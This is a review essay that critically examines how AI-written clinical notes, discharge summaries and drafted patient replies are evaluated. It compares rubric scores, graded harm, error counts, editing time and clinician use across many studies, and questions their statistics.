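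Shah and colleagues attribute part of the change to "ceiling compression", in which scores bunch near the maximum and agreement falls even if the rubrics are as good as before. In the last three versions, at least a quarter of the scores were perfect. But compression should also have reduced agreement between clinicians' rubrics and o3's, and that agreement stayed level or rose slightly. They conclude that the model-written rubrics also improved.

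That conclusion is hard to accept, because o3 wrote only 823 rubrics, one for each case. The same rubrics apparently served all seven versions, so the notes changed rather than the rubrics. The newer models may have fixed the case-specific faults that clinicians were better at listing. The remaining differences might mostly concern completeness and repetition, which every rubric had to cover. Recalculating tau without those two criteria would test this.

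A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 and o3's about $0.02. Shah and colleagues recommend using mostly model-written rubrics for routine testing, with enough clinician-written ones to check them. They also caution that two rubrics can produce the same ranking of notes even though they score different things. The first four versions are more relevant to a developer with a weak system, and on those versions o3's rubrics were a poorer substitute for a second clinician's.

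### Disagreement about the list

Checklists narrow each judgement, which greatly improved agreement among the crowd workers who rated news summaries. Savkov's results also suggest that checklists improve agreement, but neither Savkov's study nor Shah's had the same clinicians rate the same notes with and without a checklist.

Writing a checklist for each case shifts much of the disagreement from the scoring to the checklist itself. When the model in the Hyperscribe study scored a note twice with the same clinician's rubric, the two scores were usually identical. Agreement between different clinicians' rubrics was modest, so the disagreement must come mainly from what the clinicians listed and how they weighted it.

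Two checklists with the same items can rank notes in opposite orders if their weights differ. Suppose Dr. Ahn and Dr. Bell each list two items, a drug allergy and a follow-up appointment. Ahn gives the allergy 8 points and the appointment 4, and Bell does the opposite. A note that mentions only the allergy scores 67% on Ahn's list and 33% on Bell's, while a note that mentions only the appointment scores 33% on Ahn's and 67% on Bell's. The doctors prefer different notes even though they agree about what each note contains.

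This kind of disagreement is at least visible, because colleagues can read both lists and argue about whether the allergy matters more. They can't do that when all they have is a 3 and a 4 for completeness. A list can also protect raters from being swayed by fluent writing, provided whoever wrote it hasn't seen the generated text. Neither study fully met that condition. Savkov's clinicians checked each list against two generated notes before finalizing it, and the Hyperscribe clinicians wrote theirs after choosing a favorite.

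Checklists can also miss faults that nobody listed, which is a more serious weakness, but some are more prone to this than others. Savkov's raters and the DocLens models also check the note's own statements, so an invented drug lowers precision even though no one foresaw it. HealthBench and Hyperscribe scores, like RoSE's, depend only on the listed criteria. Even if a Hyperscribe rubric happens to cover accuracy, a note can lose no more than that criterion's points for an invented drug.

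Some qualities are also hard to write criteria for, so a checklist may leave them out even when they matter. The Hyperscribe clinicians struggled most with treatment plans, who had said what, and patients' emotions.

The gaps matter more when developers train models on checklists. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a medical model, says that the base model lost points on HealthBench mostly by omitting required items, not by incurring penalties. Training it to include such items raised its score on HealthBench Professional from 50% to 60%, but the answers that got worse lost about 25 points on average. The developers discarded that version. After they removed boilerplate from the training examples and shortened the training, the score reached 63%. They could see the damage because it lowered scores on listed criteria, but the score would not have shown harm to anything outside the checklist.

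## Counted errors and graded harm in discharge summaries

A checklist can show that a discharge summary left out a follow-up test, but the points deducted are only the checklist writer's estimate of how much the omission matters. Some evaluators have instead asked doctors to find the errors in a summary and grade the harm each one could do. Their results can show whether summaries rated highly for quality also have few errors, or at least harmless ones.

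The most detailed evidence comes from *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of a discharge summary from the notes for each stay. Twenty-two physicians judged its version alongside the one a UCSF physician had written at the time, without knowing which was which.

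Fourteen of the reviewers were hospitalists, doctors who specialize in caring for hospital patients. Two hospitalists checked both versions of each summary against the notes and listed omissions, inaccuracies and fabrications. They graded the potential harm of each error, and of each summary as a whole, from 0 to 7, where 1 means distress or inconvenience, 2 additional treatment, 3 temporary harm, 4 permanent harm and 7 death. The other eight reviewers were primary care and nursing facility doctors, who receive such summaries. They rated the summaries' quality but did not check them against the notes for errors.

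| Average | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Harm per error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The model's summaries had 60% more errors and more than twice the harm score, but their overall quality rating was only 0.1 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference.

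### Why the quality ratings were so close

The model's summaries scored higher than the physicians' on concision and coherence but lower on comprehensiveness. These differences nearly cancel out when the three criteria are weighted equally, with averages of 3.96 for the model and 3.95 for the physicians.

The overall rating also combines groups of doctors who disagreed.

| Reviewers | Quality, model | Quality, physicians | Preferred model | Preferred physicians |
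|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalists | 3.76 | 4.04 | 32% | 52% |
| Primary care doctors | 3.17 | 3.29 | 37% | 52% |
| Nursing facility doctors | 3.89 | 3.67 | 41% | 42% |

The hospitalists, who had just searched both versions for errors, rated the physicians' summaries clearly higher. The nursing facility doctors leaned toward the generated ones. Checking the notes may explain the difference, but hospitalists also write discharge summaries themselves and may like their colleagues' style. Showing the nursing facility doctors the lists of errors and asking them to rate again would help separate the two explanations.

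The paper reports that reviewers preferred the two versions equally, but its statistical test doesn't support that. The test (χ² = 5.2, P = .27) compared preferences between the three groups of reviewers, which recalculating it from the counts confirms, and didn't measure whether reviewers overall preferred one version. They chose the physicians' version 195 times and the model's 143 times, with 62 ties. If reviewers had no preference and their choices were independent, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 200 times. The evidence is weaker than that because four reviewers judged each pair, but it still points to a modest preference for the physicians' text.

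### Harm per error and harm per summary

Errors in the model's summaries were, on average, no more harmful than those in the physicians', but the model made more of them. Multiplying the number of errors in all 100 summaries by their average harm gives a rough estimate of total harm for each group.

| Error | Model: errors × average harm | Physicians: errors × average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 175 × 1.65 = 289 | 86 × 1.74 = 150 |
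| Inaccuracies | 93 × 0.88 = 82 | 65 × 0.97 = 63 |
| Fabrications | 23 × 1.00 = 23 | 31 × 1.00 = 31 |
| Total | 394 | 244 |

Omissions account for 139 points of the 150-point difference between the two totals. The model fabricated slightly less than the physicians did, although some of the physicians' apparent fabrications may have been true facts that nobody had written in the notes.

Average harm per error is a poor measure of safety on its own, because adding harmless errors lowers it. A summary with two errors graded 4 and 2 has an average of 3. Adding four errors graded 0 lowers the average to 1 without making the summary any safer.

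The harm grades for whole summaries are surprisingly low. The model's summaries had almost three errors each, and those errors had an average harm score of 1.35, but the average for whole summaries was only 0.84. Reviewers evidently didn't add up the harm from individual errors. They didn't always go by the worst error either, since they graded five omissions in physicians' summaries a 4 but gave no physician's summary a 4 overall.

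Part of the explanation may be that the researchers merged the two hospitalists' lists of errors but averaged their grades for each summary. Merging makes the list more complete, but averaging lowers the summary's grade when only one reviewer notices a serious error. Suppose one hospitalist notices a missing diagnosis, grades it 4 and gives the summary a 4, while the other misses it and gives the summary a 0. The merged list contains an error graded 4, but the summary's average grade is 2.

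The model made about as many severe errors as the physicians. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' were graded 4 or higher, and all but one of these 11 were omissions. The model's extra errors were therefore mostly minor, which supports the researchers' description of the overall potential for harm as low. But 100 summaries are too few to show whether the model makes severe errors more often. The researchers also chose stays of three to six days with notes short enough for the model to read, and there is more to leave out when summarizing a longer stay.

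An average harm score also treats the steps on the scale as equal, so seven summaries that each inconvenience a patient add up to the same score as one that could kill. A hospital would do better to count the errors at each level.

### A quality score and a safety score for each criterion

In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had three emergency physicians rate handoff notes, which tell ward doctors what happened to a patient in the emergency department. The raters scored 50 notes by a version of Llama 2, a small open model, and the 50 notes that physicians had written for the same patients. They gave two scores from 1 to 5 on each criterion, one for quality and one for safety. A safety score of 1 meant a life-threatening risk, and 5 meant no identified risk. The raters had to assume that nobody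 would correct the note.

| Criterion | Quality, model | Quality, physicians | Safety, model | Safety, physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 | 4.20 | 4.50 |
| Curation | 4.24 | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.90 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 | 4.74 | 4.94 |

The model's notes had the same average quality for completeness and readability, but very different safety scores. Thirteen of the 150 safety ratings for completeness were 2s, compared with one for readability. The published averages don't quite match the distributions, but both show the same pattern. A rubric that adds up quality scores would weight readability and completeness equally, although these physicians considered gaps in content much more dangerous.

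For overall safety, the model averaged 4.06 and the physicians 4.50. The difference was clearer in the low ratings, where the model received eleven 2s and the physicians received one.

No note received a 1, but 50 model notes are too few to rule out a rare life-threatening error. The three raters had also helped correct the notes used to train the model, so they weren't independent judges of its work. The model's notes did better than the physicians' on all six automatic measures the team tried, a more favorable result than the model got from the human raters.

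### Major and minor errors, sentence by sentence

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses labels for individual sentences instead of scores. GPT-4 wrote the notes, mostly from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence in a note, and whether the note included each clinically relevant sentence from the transcript. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise.

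| | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Fabrications were more than twice as likely as omissions to be major, but omissions were so common that major omissions still outnumbered major fabrications by more than three to one. The first comparison is needed to decide which kind of sentence to check most carefully, and the second to estimate how dangerous a whole note is.

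The UCSF hospitalists, by contrast, graded the average omission as more harmful than the average fabrication. The difference may come from how the teams counted. Asgari's doctors went through the transcript line by line, which turns up many small omissions, while a hospitalist reading several days of notes probably lists only the omissions that stand out.

The percentages seem reassuring partly because their denominators are large. A rate of 1.47% of sentences means one fabrication for every two or three notes. The omission rate is even harder to interpret because its denominator includes every sentence in the transcript. More small talk between patients and doctors would lower the rate without improving the notes.

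The totals also combine 18 experiments with different prompts and methods, including one with notes by clinicians, so they don't describe any one system. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing, and its 25 notes contained 25 major fabrications and 47 major omissions. With the best prompts, 25 notes contained two major fabrications and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, the company whose prompts they were testing. They say such results are better than human error rates, but the human figures come from another study with different raters.

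They graded risk by combining an error's severity with its likelihood, as manufacturers do for medical devices. The lowest likelihood band is under 1%, but one faulty note in 25 is 4%, so an experiment of this size can't distinguish a very rare error from one that happens in a few percent of notes.

### Harm from choosing the worse of two summaries

Physicians in Van Veen and colleagues' study preferred GPT-4's short summaries mainly for their completeness. To study harm, the researchers selected 27 pairs of radiology summaries and 44 pairs of problem lists in which physicians had seen a difference in completeness or correctness. For each pair, physicians imagined that a hospital used the worse summary instead of the better one, then judged the extent of possible harm (none; mild or moderate harm; or severe harm or death) and its likelihood (low, medium or high).

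The researchers reported a likelihood of harm of 12% for GPT-4's summaries and 14% for the experts'. For the extent of harm, the figures were 16% and 22%. It's unclear exactly what these percentages represent. The two figures for extent add up to 38%, although physicians graded at most 36% of the pairs.

The researchers calculated the percentages over all the pairs and assumed that the ungraded pairs involved no harm. That is reasonable for judging which summary is safer, since choosing between two equally good summaries makes no difference. But the percentages don't show whether either summary is safe. If GPT-4 and the expert both left out a dangerous diagnosis, physicians would probably have rated the two summaries as equal, and the pair would have counted as harmless.

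The four studies therefore attach the word "harm" to different judgements.

| Study | What raters judged | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | Each error and each summary | 0 (none) to 7 (death) | Not scored separately |
| Hartman and colleagues | Each criterion and each note | 5 (no risk) to 1 (life-threatening) | Not scored separately |
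| Asgari and colleagues | Each sentence, then the major errors | Minor or major, then five levels | Five levels, based on frequency |
| Van Veen and colleagues | The worse summary in a pair | Three levels | Three levels |

Without a separate score for likelihood, a 4 could mean either that permanent harm is probable or that it is barely conceivable.

### Whether raters agree on harm

The UCSF researchers adapted their scale from one that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) designed and American hospitals use to report incidents. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two surveys in which quality and safety managers graded the same written scenarios. Kappa was 0.51 for one version of the scale and 0.47 for the next, rising to 0.58 among more experienced raters. In three of the nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of respondents chose the same grade.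 Respondents using the older version had trouble distinguishing temporary harm (level 3 on the UCSF scale) from an injury that only required additional treatment (level 2). AHRQ PSNet (2015) summarizes a study of nurses that also found relatively poor agreement.

Those raters were grading harm that had already happened in the scenario. Grading an error in a summary is probably harder, because the rater has to guess whether the next doctor will notice it and what that doctor will do.

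Evaluations of generated text rarely measure this agreement. Hartman and colleagues report ICCs of 0.59 to 0.79 for their quality scores but none for safety. Asgari and colleagues had a senior clinician settle disagreements but report no agreement coefficient. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), reviewers agreed 92% to 96% of the time on whether an error was present. But a single physician graded the harm, so we don't know whether another physician would have given the same grades.

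Random disagreement shouldn't bias a comparison of average harm when the same blinded reviewers grade both versions, as they did at UCSF. It matters more for counts of severe errors. These were six and five, so regrading one or two errors from 3 to 4 could reverse which version had more.

Severe errors can also come from a study's setup. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4 emergency notes after software had removed identifying details. The model filled one gap by attributing a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. That error received a 6, the highest grade in the study, but the original record wouldn't have had the gap.

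### Harm grades for a newer model

Stanford (2026) describes a pilot in which physicians at Stanford Health Care received drafts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. This model is more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, though newer models have since surpassed it. The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in two. They judged that 88 of the drafts had no potential for harm, even if left unedited. Of the other 12, they judged that nine could cause mild harm but were unlikely to, two were likely or extremely likely to cause mild harm, and one was likely to cause moderate harm.

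These drafts appear to have far fewer errors than GPT-4 Turbo's, probably in part because the model is newer. But the Stanford physicians may also have missed more errors, since they were filling in a form during ordinary work, while the UCSF hospitalists had searched the notes for errors. The Stanford physicians did have the advantage of knowing the patients.

The feedback also came mainly from drafts that physicians had used. They commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they didn't (7%). If some physicians rejected drafts because of dangerous mistakes, most of those mistakes would be missing from the harm figures.

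### What a correctness score leaves out

One wrong word can make a summary dangerous. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a summary that called a patient's moderate aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) "severe", which could lead a doctor to treat the patient inappropriately. A rater scoring from 1 to 5 might give that summary a 4 because everything else in it is right, and also give a 4 to a summary with the wrong date for an X-ray.

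In Hartman's results, none of the 150 correctness ratings for the model's notes was below 3, and the average was 4.52, the model's best score on any quality criterion. Yet when the same physicians graded the safety of one kind of incorrectness, faulty logic, they gave 11 ratings of 2. In each of those cases, a physician saw a significant risk in a note whose correctness that physician had rated as at least middling.

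An average gives even less detail. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons made 150 ratings of correctness, which averaged 3.56. The researchers considered an average of 3 or more acceptable for drafts that a clinician would check. But 35 of the ratings, or 23%, were 1s or 2s. In 26 of those, the problem at first appeared to be a wrong date after surgery, while others concerned details such as the wording of medications. A hospital can't tell from the score alone which kind of problem it has.

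Correctness scores usually don't cover omissions. In the UCSF totals, omissions made up 73% of the graded harm in the model's summaries, so even a perfect measure of correctness would have missed most of the harm. Missing content may also be why the clinicians in the study by Mehri and colleagues trusted the model's summaries less, despite equal median scores for correctness.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, argue that a good average score should not make up for a serious error. They cite a pilot in which reviewers found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of 356 notes written from recorded consultations. They propose "stop rules", under which a hospital would suspend the system and investigate after any serious uncorrected error. Nobody has tested these rules prospectively. If clinicians agree on harm only as well as the managers in the AHRQ surveys did, they will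 often disagree about whether an error is serious enough to trigger a stop rule.

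## Ratings compared with editing, time and use

Doctors who grade the harm in a summary are predicting what a colleague would do with it. Some researchers have instead recorded what clinicians do with a generated text, including how much of it they change, how long that takes, and whether they use it at all. Lyons and colleagues, by contrast, asked physicians for their opinion on whether they could manage with a note, and found a correlation of 0.48 between the answers and PDQI-9 totals. Records of editing, time and use also don't measure what happened to the patient.

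### Editing time and the number of errors

*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) describes the checklist-free study that Savkov's team later tried to improve on. Five general practitioners (GPs) listened to 57 mock consultations and corrected five notes on each, four written by language models and one by the doctor who held the consultation. Software tracked and timed the changes. The GPs then listed each note's incorrect statements and omissions.

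| Average per note | Doctors' notes | Generated notes |
|---|---|---|
| Editing time | 96.5 seconds | 136.4 seconds |
| Incorrect statements | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Sentences | 16.9 | 21.5 |

Editing time had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the number of incorrect statements, 0.78 with the number of omissions, and 0.83 with their sum. Its correlation with note length was only 0.41. The correlation is probably higher for omissions than for incorrect statements because typing in a missing fact takes longer than deleting a false one.

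The averages also suggest how much time better notes could save. The generated notes had 5.3 more faults than the doctors' notes and took 40 seconds longer to correct, or about 7.5 seconds per extra fault. At that rate, a note with no faults would still take just under a minute to check. Two averages are weak evidence for this estimate, but some of the time clearly goes on reading, which even accurate notes would require.

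The correlation of 0.83 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the GPs made their lists by copying passages out of their own tracked changes, so a GP who changed more would usually list more. It shows that corrections take time, but not that one clinician's rating predicts how long another will spend editing, which is what a hospital would want to know. The correlation between one clinician's rating and another's editing time would almost certainly be lower, since Krippendorff's alpha between the GPs was only 0.54 for how they ranked notes by editing time, and they agreed even less about omissions.

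Editing time is also a poor measure of how dangerous an error is. The GPs marked some errors as critical, but adding a missing drug allergy takes no longer than adding a trivial detail. Some edits don't correct errors at all. A senior clinician reviewed one doctor's note that the GPs had corrected and found nothing wrong with it. The GPs had marked conditions as incorrect because the doctor had inferred them without the patient stating them.

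Moramarco and colleagues also tested 18 automatic measures against the GPs' work. One of the best was Levenshtein distance, the number of characters someone must add, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The distance between a generated note and its corrected version had a correlation of 0.78 with editing time, but it can be calculated only after someone has edited the note. When they measured the distance to the consulting doctor's own note instead, the correlation fell to 0.55.

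### How much residents changed

Levenshtein distance was the main measure in a New York University study of hospital courses, the part of a discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) first wrote a standard with four criteria. A hospital course should be complete (covering the patient's presentation, treatment and condition at discharge), concise (only relevant information), cohesive (an easy-to-follow narrative that shows the clinical reasoning) and confabulation-free (accurate, with nothing invented).

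Ten residents then edited hospital courses for 100 patients. Each course had two versions, one generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used together and one that physicians had written at the time. The residents didn't know which was which. They had 10 minutes to read the record and three minutes to bring each version up to the standard.

| Average per hospital course | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
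| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Total character edits | 617 | 782 |
| Percentage edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |

The percentage edited is the total number of edits divided by the length of the original or the edited version, whichever is longer. The model's drafts were longer, which lowers their percentage. The difference in total edits was not statistically significant (P = .63). Residents removed about as much from both kinds of draft but added much less to the model's.

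Small and colleagues conclude that the model's drafts were closer to their standard. However, they had spent six weeks refining the prompt to fit that standard, while the physicians had written their text during ordinary work. Physicians who had studied the standard might also have written text that needed less editing. Because of the three-minute limit, the figures measure only what residents changed in that time, which may be less than the text needed.

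Eight hospitalists then compared the edited versions, with two judging each pair. They used a scale from −10 (the physicians' version is significantly better) to 10 (the model's is significantly better).

| Criterion | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 3.00 |
| Concise | −1.02 |
| Cohesive | 0.70 |
| Confabulation-free | −0.98 |
| Sum | 1.70 |

The model's versions were more complete and the physicians' had fewer confabulations, and both differences were statistically significant. The summed scores showed no significant difference, which again hid the trade-off between missing and false content.

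The two hospitalists gave the same answer 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the criterion, and were within one point of each other 63% to 88% of the time. Raters choosing at random among the five possible answers would match 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time. Chance agreement is higher for confabulations, because the hospitalists saw no difference in 64.5% of their evaluations, slightly preferred the physicians' version in 21.5%, strongly preferred it in 4.5%, and preferred the model's in 9.5%. Two raters drawing answers at random from that distribution would match about 47% of the time. The highest agreement on any criterion was also 47%, so the hospitalists agreed about confabulations no more often than chance would predict.

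The average difference could still be real. Hospitalists rated the physicians' version freer of confabulations 52 times and the model's 19 times, and they may have noticed different errors in the same text. But one hospitalist's rating is evidently a poor predictor of whether a second would recognize a confabulation in the same hospital course.

Small and colleagues describe their result as the first evidence that drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. They didn't assess harm, and the hospitalists attributed many of the confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The study used older models whose input limits forced them to work from summaries of summaries, which newer models don't need. Nobody rated the drafts before editing, so the ratings can't show how many false statements the residents caught, or whether better drafts needed fewer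 edits.

### When editing lowers the score

The Korean emergency department study mentioned earlier, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), collected ratings of drafts both before and after editing. Six physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited drafts for the same cases from a small model that the team had trained on the department's own notes. Three other emergency physicians rated the physicians' own notes, the unedited drafts and the edited drafts from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

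| | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness | Clinical utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.11 | 3.85 |
| Unedited draft | 4.34 | 4.45 | 3.98 | 4.16 |
| Edited draft | 4.23 | 4.38 | 4.23 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise but less complete, and left their clinical utility unchanged. The physicians apparently cut material that the raters would have kept. In cases involving other specialists, the raters found the unedited drafts more useful.

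The edited notes scored slightly lower for correctness than the drafts, even though five of the six physicians deleted the one confabulation the team found in the 50 drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. The physicians may have introduced errors of their own, which the team would have missed because it checked only the drafts. Or the raters may not have been able to measure correctness this finely. The intraclass correlation for correctness was 0.39 for the three raters together, which by the Spearman-Brown formula is about 0.18 for a single rater.

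Repetition may also have influenced the raters, who saw each draft six times, each time beside a different physician's notes. When Song and colleagues analyzed only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise than the drafts, but the other differences were no longer significant. That analysis used a sixth of the data, so it could easily have missed a small loss of completeness.

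The physician who left the splint in the draft was the least experienced of the six. If drafts were scored by number of edits, leaving it in would improve the draft's score. A draft may receive few edits because it was good or because nobody checked it properly, and evaluators can distinguish these cases only by searching separately for errors.

The median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with a draft. But the physicians always wrote by hand first, so some of the reduction may be because they had already worked through every case before they saw the drafts.

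Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without drafts. Seventeen doctors in Kyoto University Hospital's eye department finished the trial, eight with drafts and nine without. Each wrote a discharge summary and then a referral letter for six invented patients. The drafts came from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model that filled in a template.

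| | Discharge summary | Referral letter |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, written by hand (0 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Quality, unedited draft | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Quality, edited draft | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Time with a draft, compared with writing by hand | 59 seconds less | 53 seconds more |

Neither difference in time was statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for summaries ran from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost. If the two estimates are accurate, they almost cancel out for a patient who needs both documents. Both differences became significant when Takayama and colleagues treated every document as independent in another analysis. But each doctor wrote six documents of each type, and a doctor who writes one quickly tends to write the others quickly too, so the precision of the estimates depends more on the number of doctors than on the number of documents.

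The referral letters had worse drafts than the summaries and also took longer to edit than to write, which fits the findings of Moramarco and colleagues. Takayama and colleagues suggest that this is because referral letters vary more and don't suit a fixed template. Another possible reason is that the doctors always wrote the summary first, so they already knew the patient when they reached the letter. Writing the letter by hand took less than three minutes, so a draft could save little time.

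In Kyoto, edited drafts scored 1.8 points higher than unedited ones for summaries and 2.7 points higher for letters. In Seoul, editing made no difference to clinical utility, because the drafts already scored higher than the physicians' own notes and there was less to repair. The Kyoto ratings are hard to judge because only one ophthalmologist rated each case, so nobody could measure agreement. The raters also correctly guessed which of three methods the doctors had used to produce a document 56% to 76% of the time.

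### Draft replies to patients

In all of these studies, clinicians edited a draft because the researchers asked them to. Some record systems offer clinicians drafted replies to patients' messages, and the clinician is free to ignore the draft.

Clinicians usually write their own replies to patient messages, even when they are shown an AI draft. In a study described in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, providers started from the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one. An earlier pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, reported average use of 20% after five weeks. Yet in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, primary care physicians rated drafts as highly as health professionals' replies for information and higher for communication, though agreement between raters was poor. *A scoping review of studies on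 secure messaging through patient portals* found across 35 studies that raters often judge drafts to be as good as clinicians' replies or better, but that few clinicians use them in real pilots and nearly all the drafts need editing.

Good ratings weren't enough to earn clinicians' trust in the Groningen discharge summaries either, which suggests that raters and users want different things. Raters judge whether a reply is good, while a clinician who has already decided what to tell the patient needs to know whether the draft says that and whether fixing it would be quicker than typing two sentences. The drafts also tend to be longer than clinicians' own replies.

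The time saved was small. At New York University, the median reply took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without. If we treat the medians as averages, saving 24 seconds on the fifth of messages where providers used a draft comes to less than five seconds per message overall. Spending a few seconds reading each unused draft would offset that saving. Providers may also have used drafts mainly for easy messages, in which case the drafts saved even less time.

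Clinicians' sense of their workload can differ from the measured time. In the earlier pilot, clinicians' scores for task load and emotional exhaustion improved, but the time they spent reading and writing did not change. Conversely, in *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021), correcting a consultation note was nearly always faster than writing one, but one physician worried that it took more mental effort.

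The most direct evidence that scores correlate with use comes from *Application of unified health large language model evaluation framework* (Hong, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), which studied the reply-drafting feature of Epic, a widely used health record system. The drafts were fluent and clear but weaker on coherence and completeness. Clinicians' decisions to use a draft correlated strongly with quantitative metrics of its quality. These metrics were automatic, so the result doesn't show that a human rater's score for completeness would predict the same decisions. Any metric that compares a draft with the reply the clinician eventually sent would also rise whenever the clinician used the draft, so a metric meant to predict use has to work without that reply.

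Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated editing rather than observing it, by comparing drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. They assumed that a clinician would delete whatever in the draft had no match in the reply and add whatever was missing. For 300 real messages, drafts by three small models covered 26% of the clinician's reply, but only 7% of the draft's content had a match in that reply. Training the models on past replies raised the share of the draft with a match to 15% but lowered the share of the clinician's reply that was covered to 16%.

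These figures, which imply that a clinician would have to rewrite almost everything, probably overstate the work, because clinicians accept wording they would never have chosen themselves. In Seoul, the edited notes overlapped more with the model's drafts (0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the same physician's handwritten notes on the same cases (0.69). The estimate by Seegmiller and colleagues may be a better guide to how differently models and clinicians write than to how much work a draft creates.

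### Whether a summary keeps the diagnosis

Researchers can also test a summary's usefulness by using it for a task. In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could identify heart failure from a summary of a patient's admission note. They used 64,734 notes and three kinds of summary. "One-step" summaries condensed the whole note at once, "structured" ones gave a sentence to each of four topics, and "distilled" ones condensed the structured summaries further. They trained three models to make the diagnosis from the full notes and from each kind of summary.

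They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen patient with heart failure as more likely to have it than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. An LLM judge also scored the summaries from 1 to 5.

| | Average words | Relevance | Freedom from fabrication | Actionability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | – | – | – | 0.938 |
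| One-step | 262 | 4.19 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 0.927 |
| Structured | 195 | 3.96 | 3.70 | 3.53 | 0.921 |
| Distilled | 87 | 3.99 | 3.92 | 3.53 | 0.900 |

The distilled summaries scored best on avoiding fabrication but worst on prediction. A short summary has less room for false statements, but also for the facts that point to a diagnosis. Relevance and actionability scores agreed more closely with prediction, since the one-step summaries ranked first on both and on AUROC. Two clinicians also preferred one-step to distilled summaries on those two criteria, in nine of 12 comparisons each, though so few comparisons are not conclusive.

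The ranking to match covers only three kinds of summary. Most of the distilled summaries' deficit comes from one of the three predicting models, whose AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.873. AUROC for the other two fell by less than 0.03.

Oss Boll and colleagues say that summaries keep 93% to 99% of the original performance, but they measure from zero, and guessing already scores 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the distilled summaries kept 91% of the full notes' advantage (0.400 out of 0.438), compared with 96% measured from zero. Oss Boll and colleagues also describe these summaries as about 20 times smaller, but at 87 words they are about a fifth as long as the 412-word notes.

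This test is objective and can cover thousands of summaries without rater fatigue. But it measures whether a trained model can find one diagnosis, not whether a doctor would make better decisions. The notes included medical histories and current medications, so some summaries might need only to repeat a diagnosis already in the record. A summary could also keep every sign of heart failure but leave out a dangerous allergy, and its score would not drop.

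### Useful to whom

Readers may also need different things from the same text. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the impression, the short conclusion of a radiology report, for each of 200 scans of cancer patients. One was by the original radiologist, one by a commercial model trained on that radiologist's past reports, and one by GPT-4.1. The original radiologists judged their own cases at least six months later. Three other radiologists and three oncologists, who are among the intended readers of such reports, also judged impressions. None of the judges were told the source of each impression.

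| Preferred impression | Radiologist's | Trained model's | GPT-4.1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Other radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

(These shares follow from the published differences between them, if every rater chose one impression per case.)

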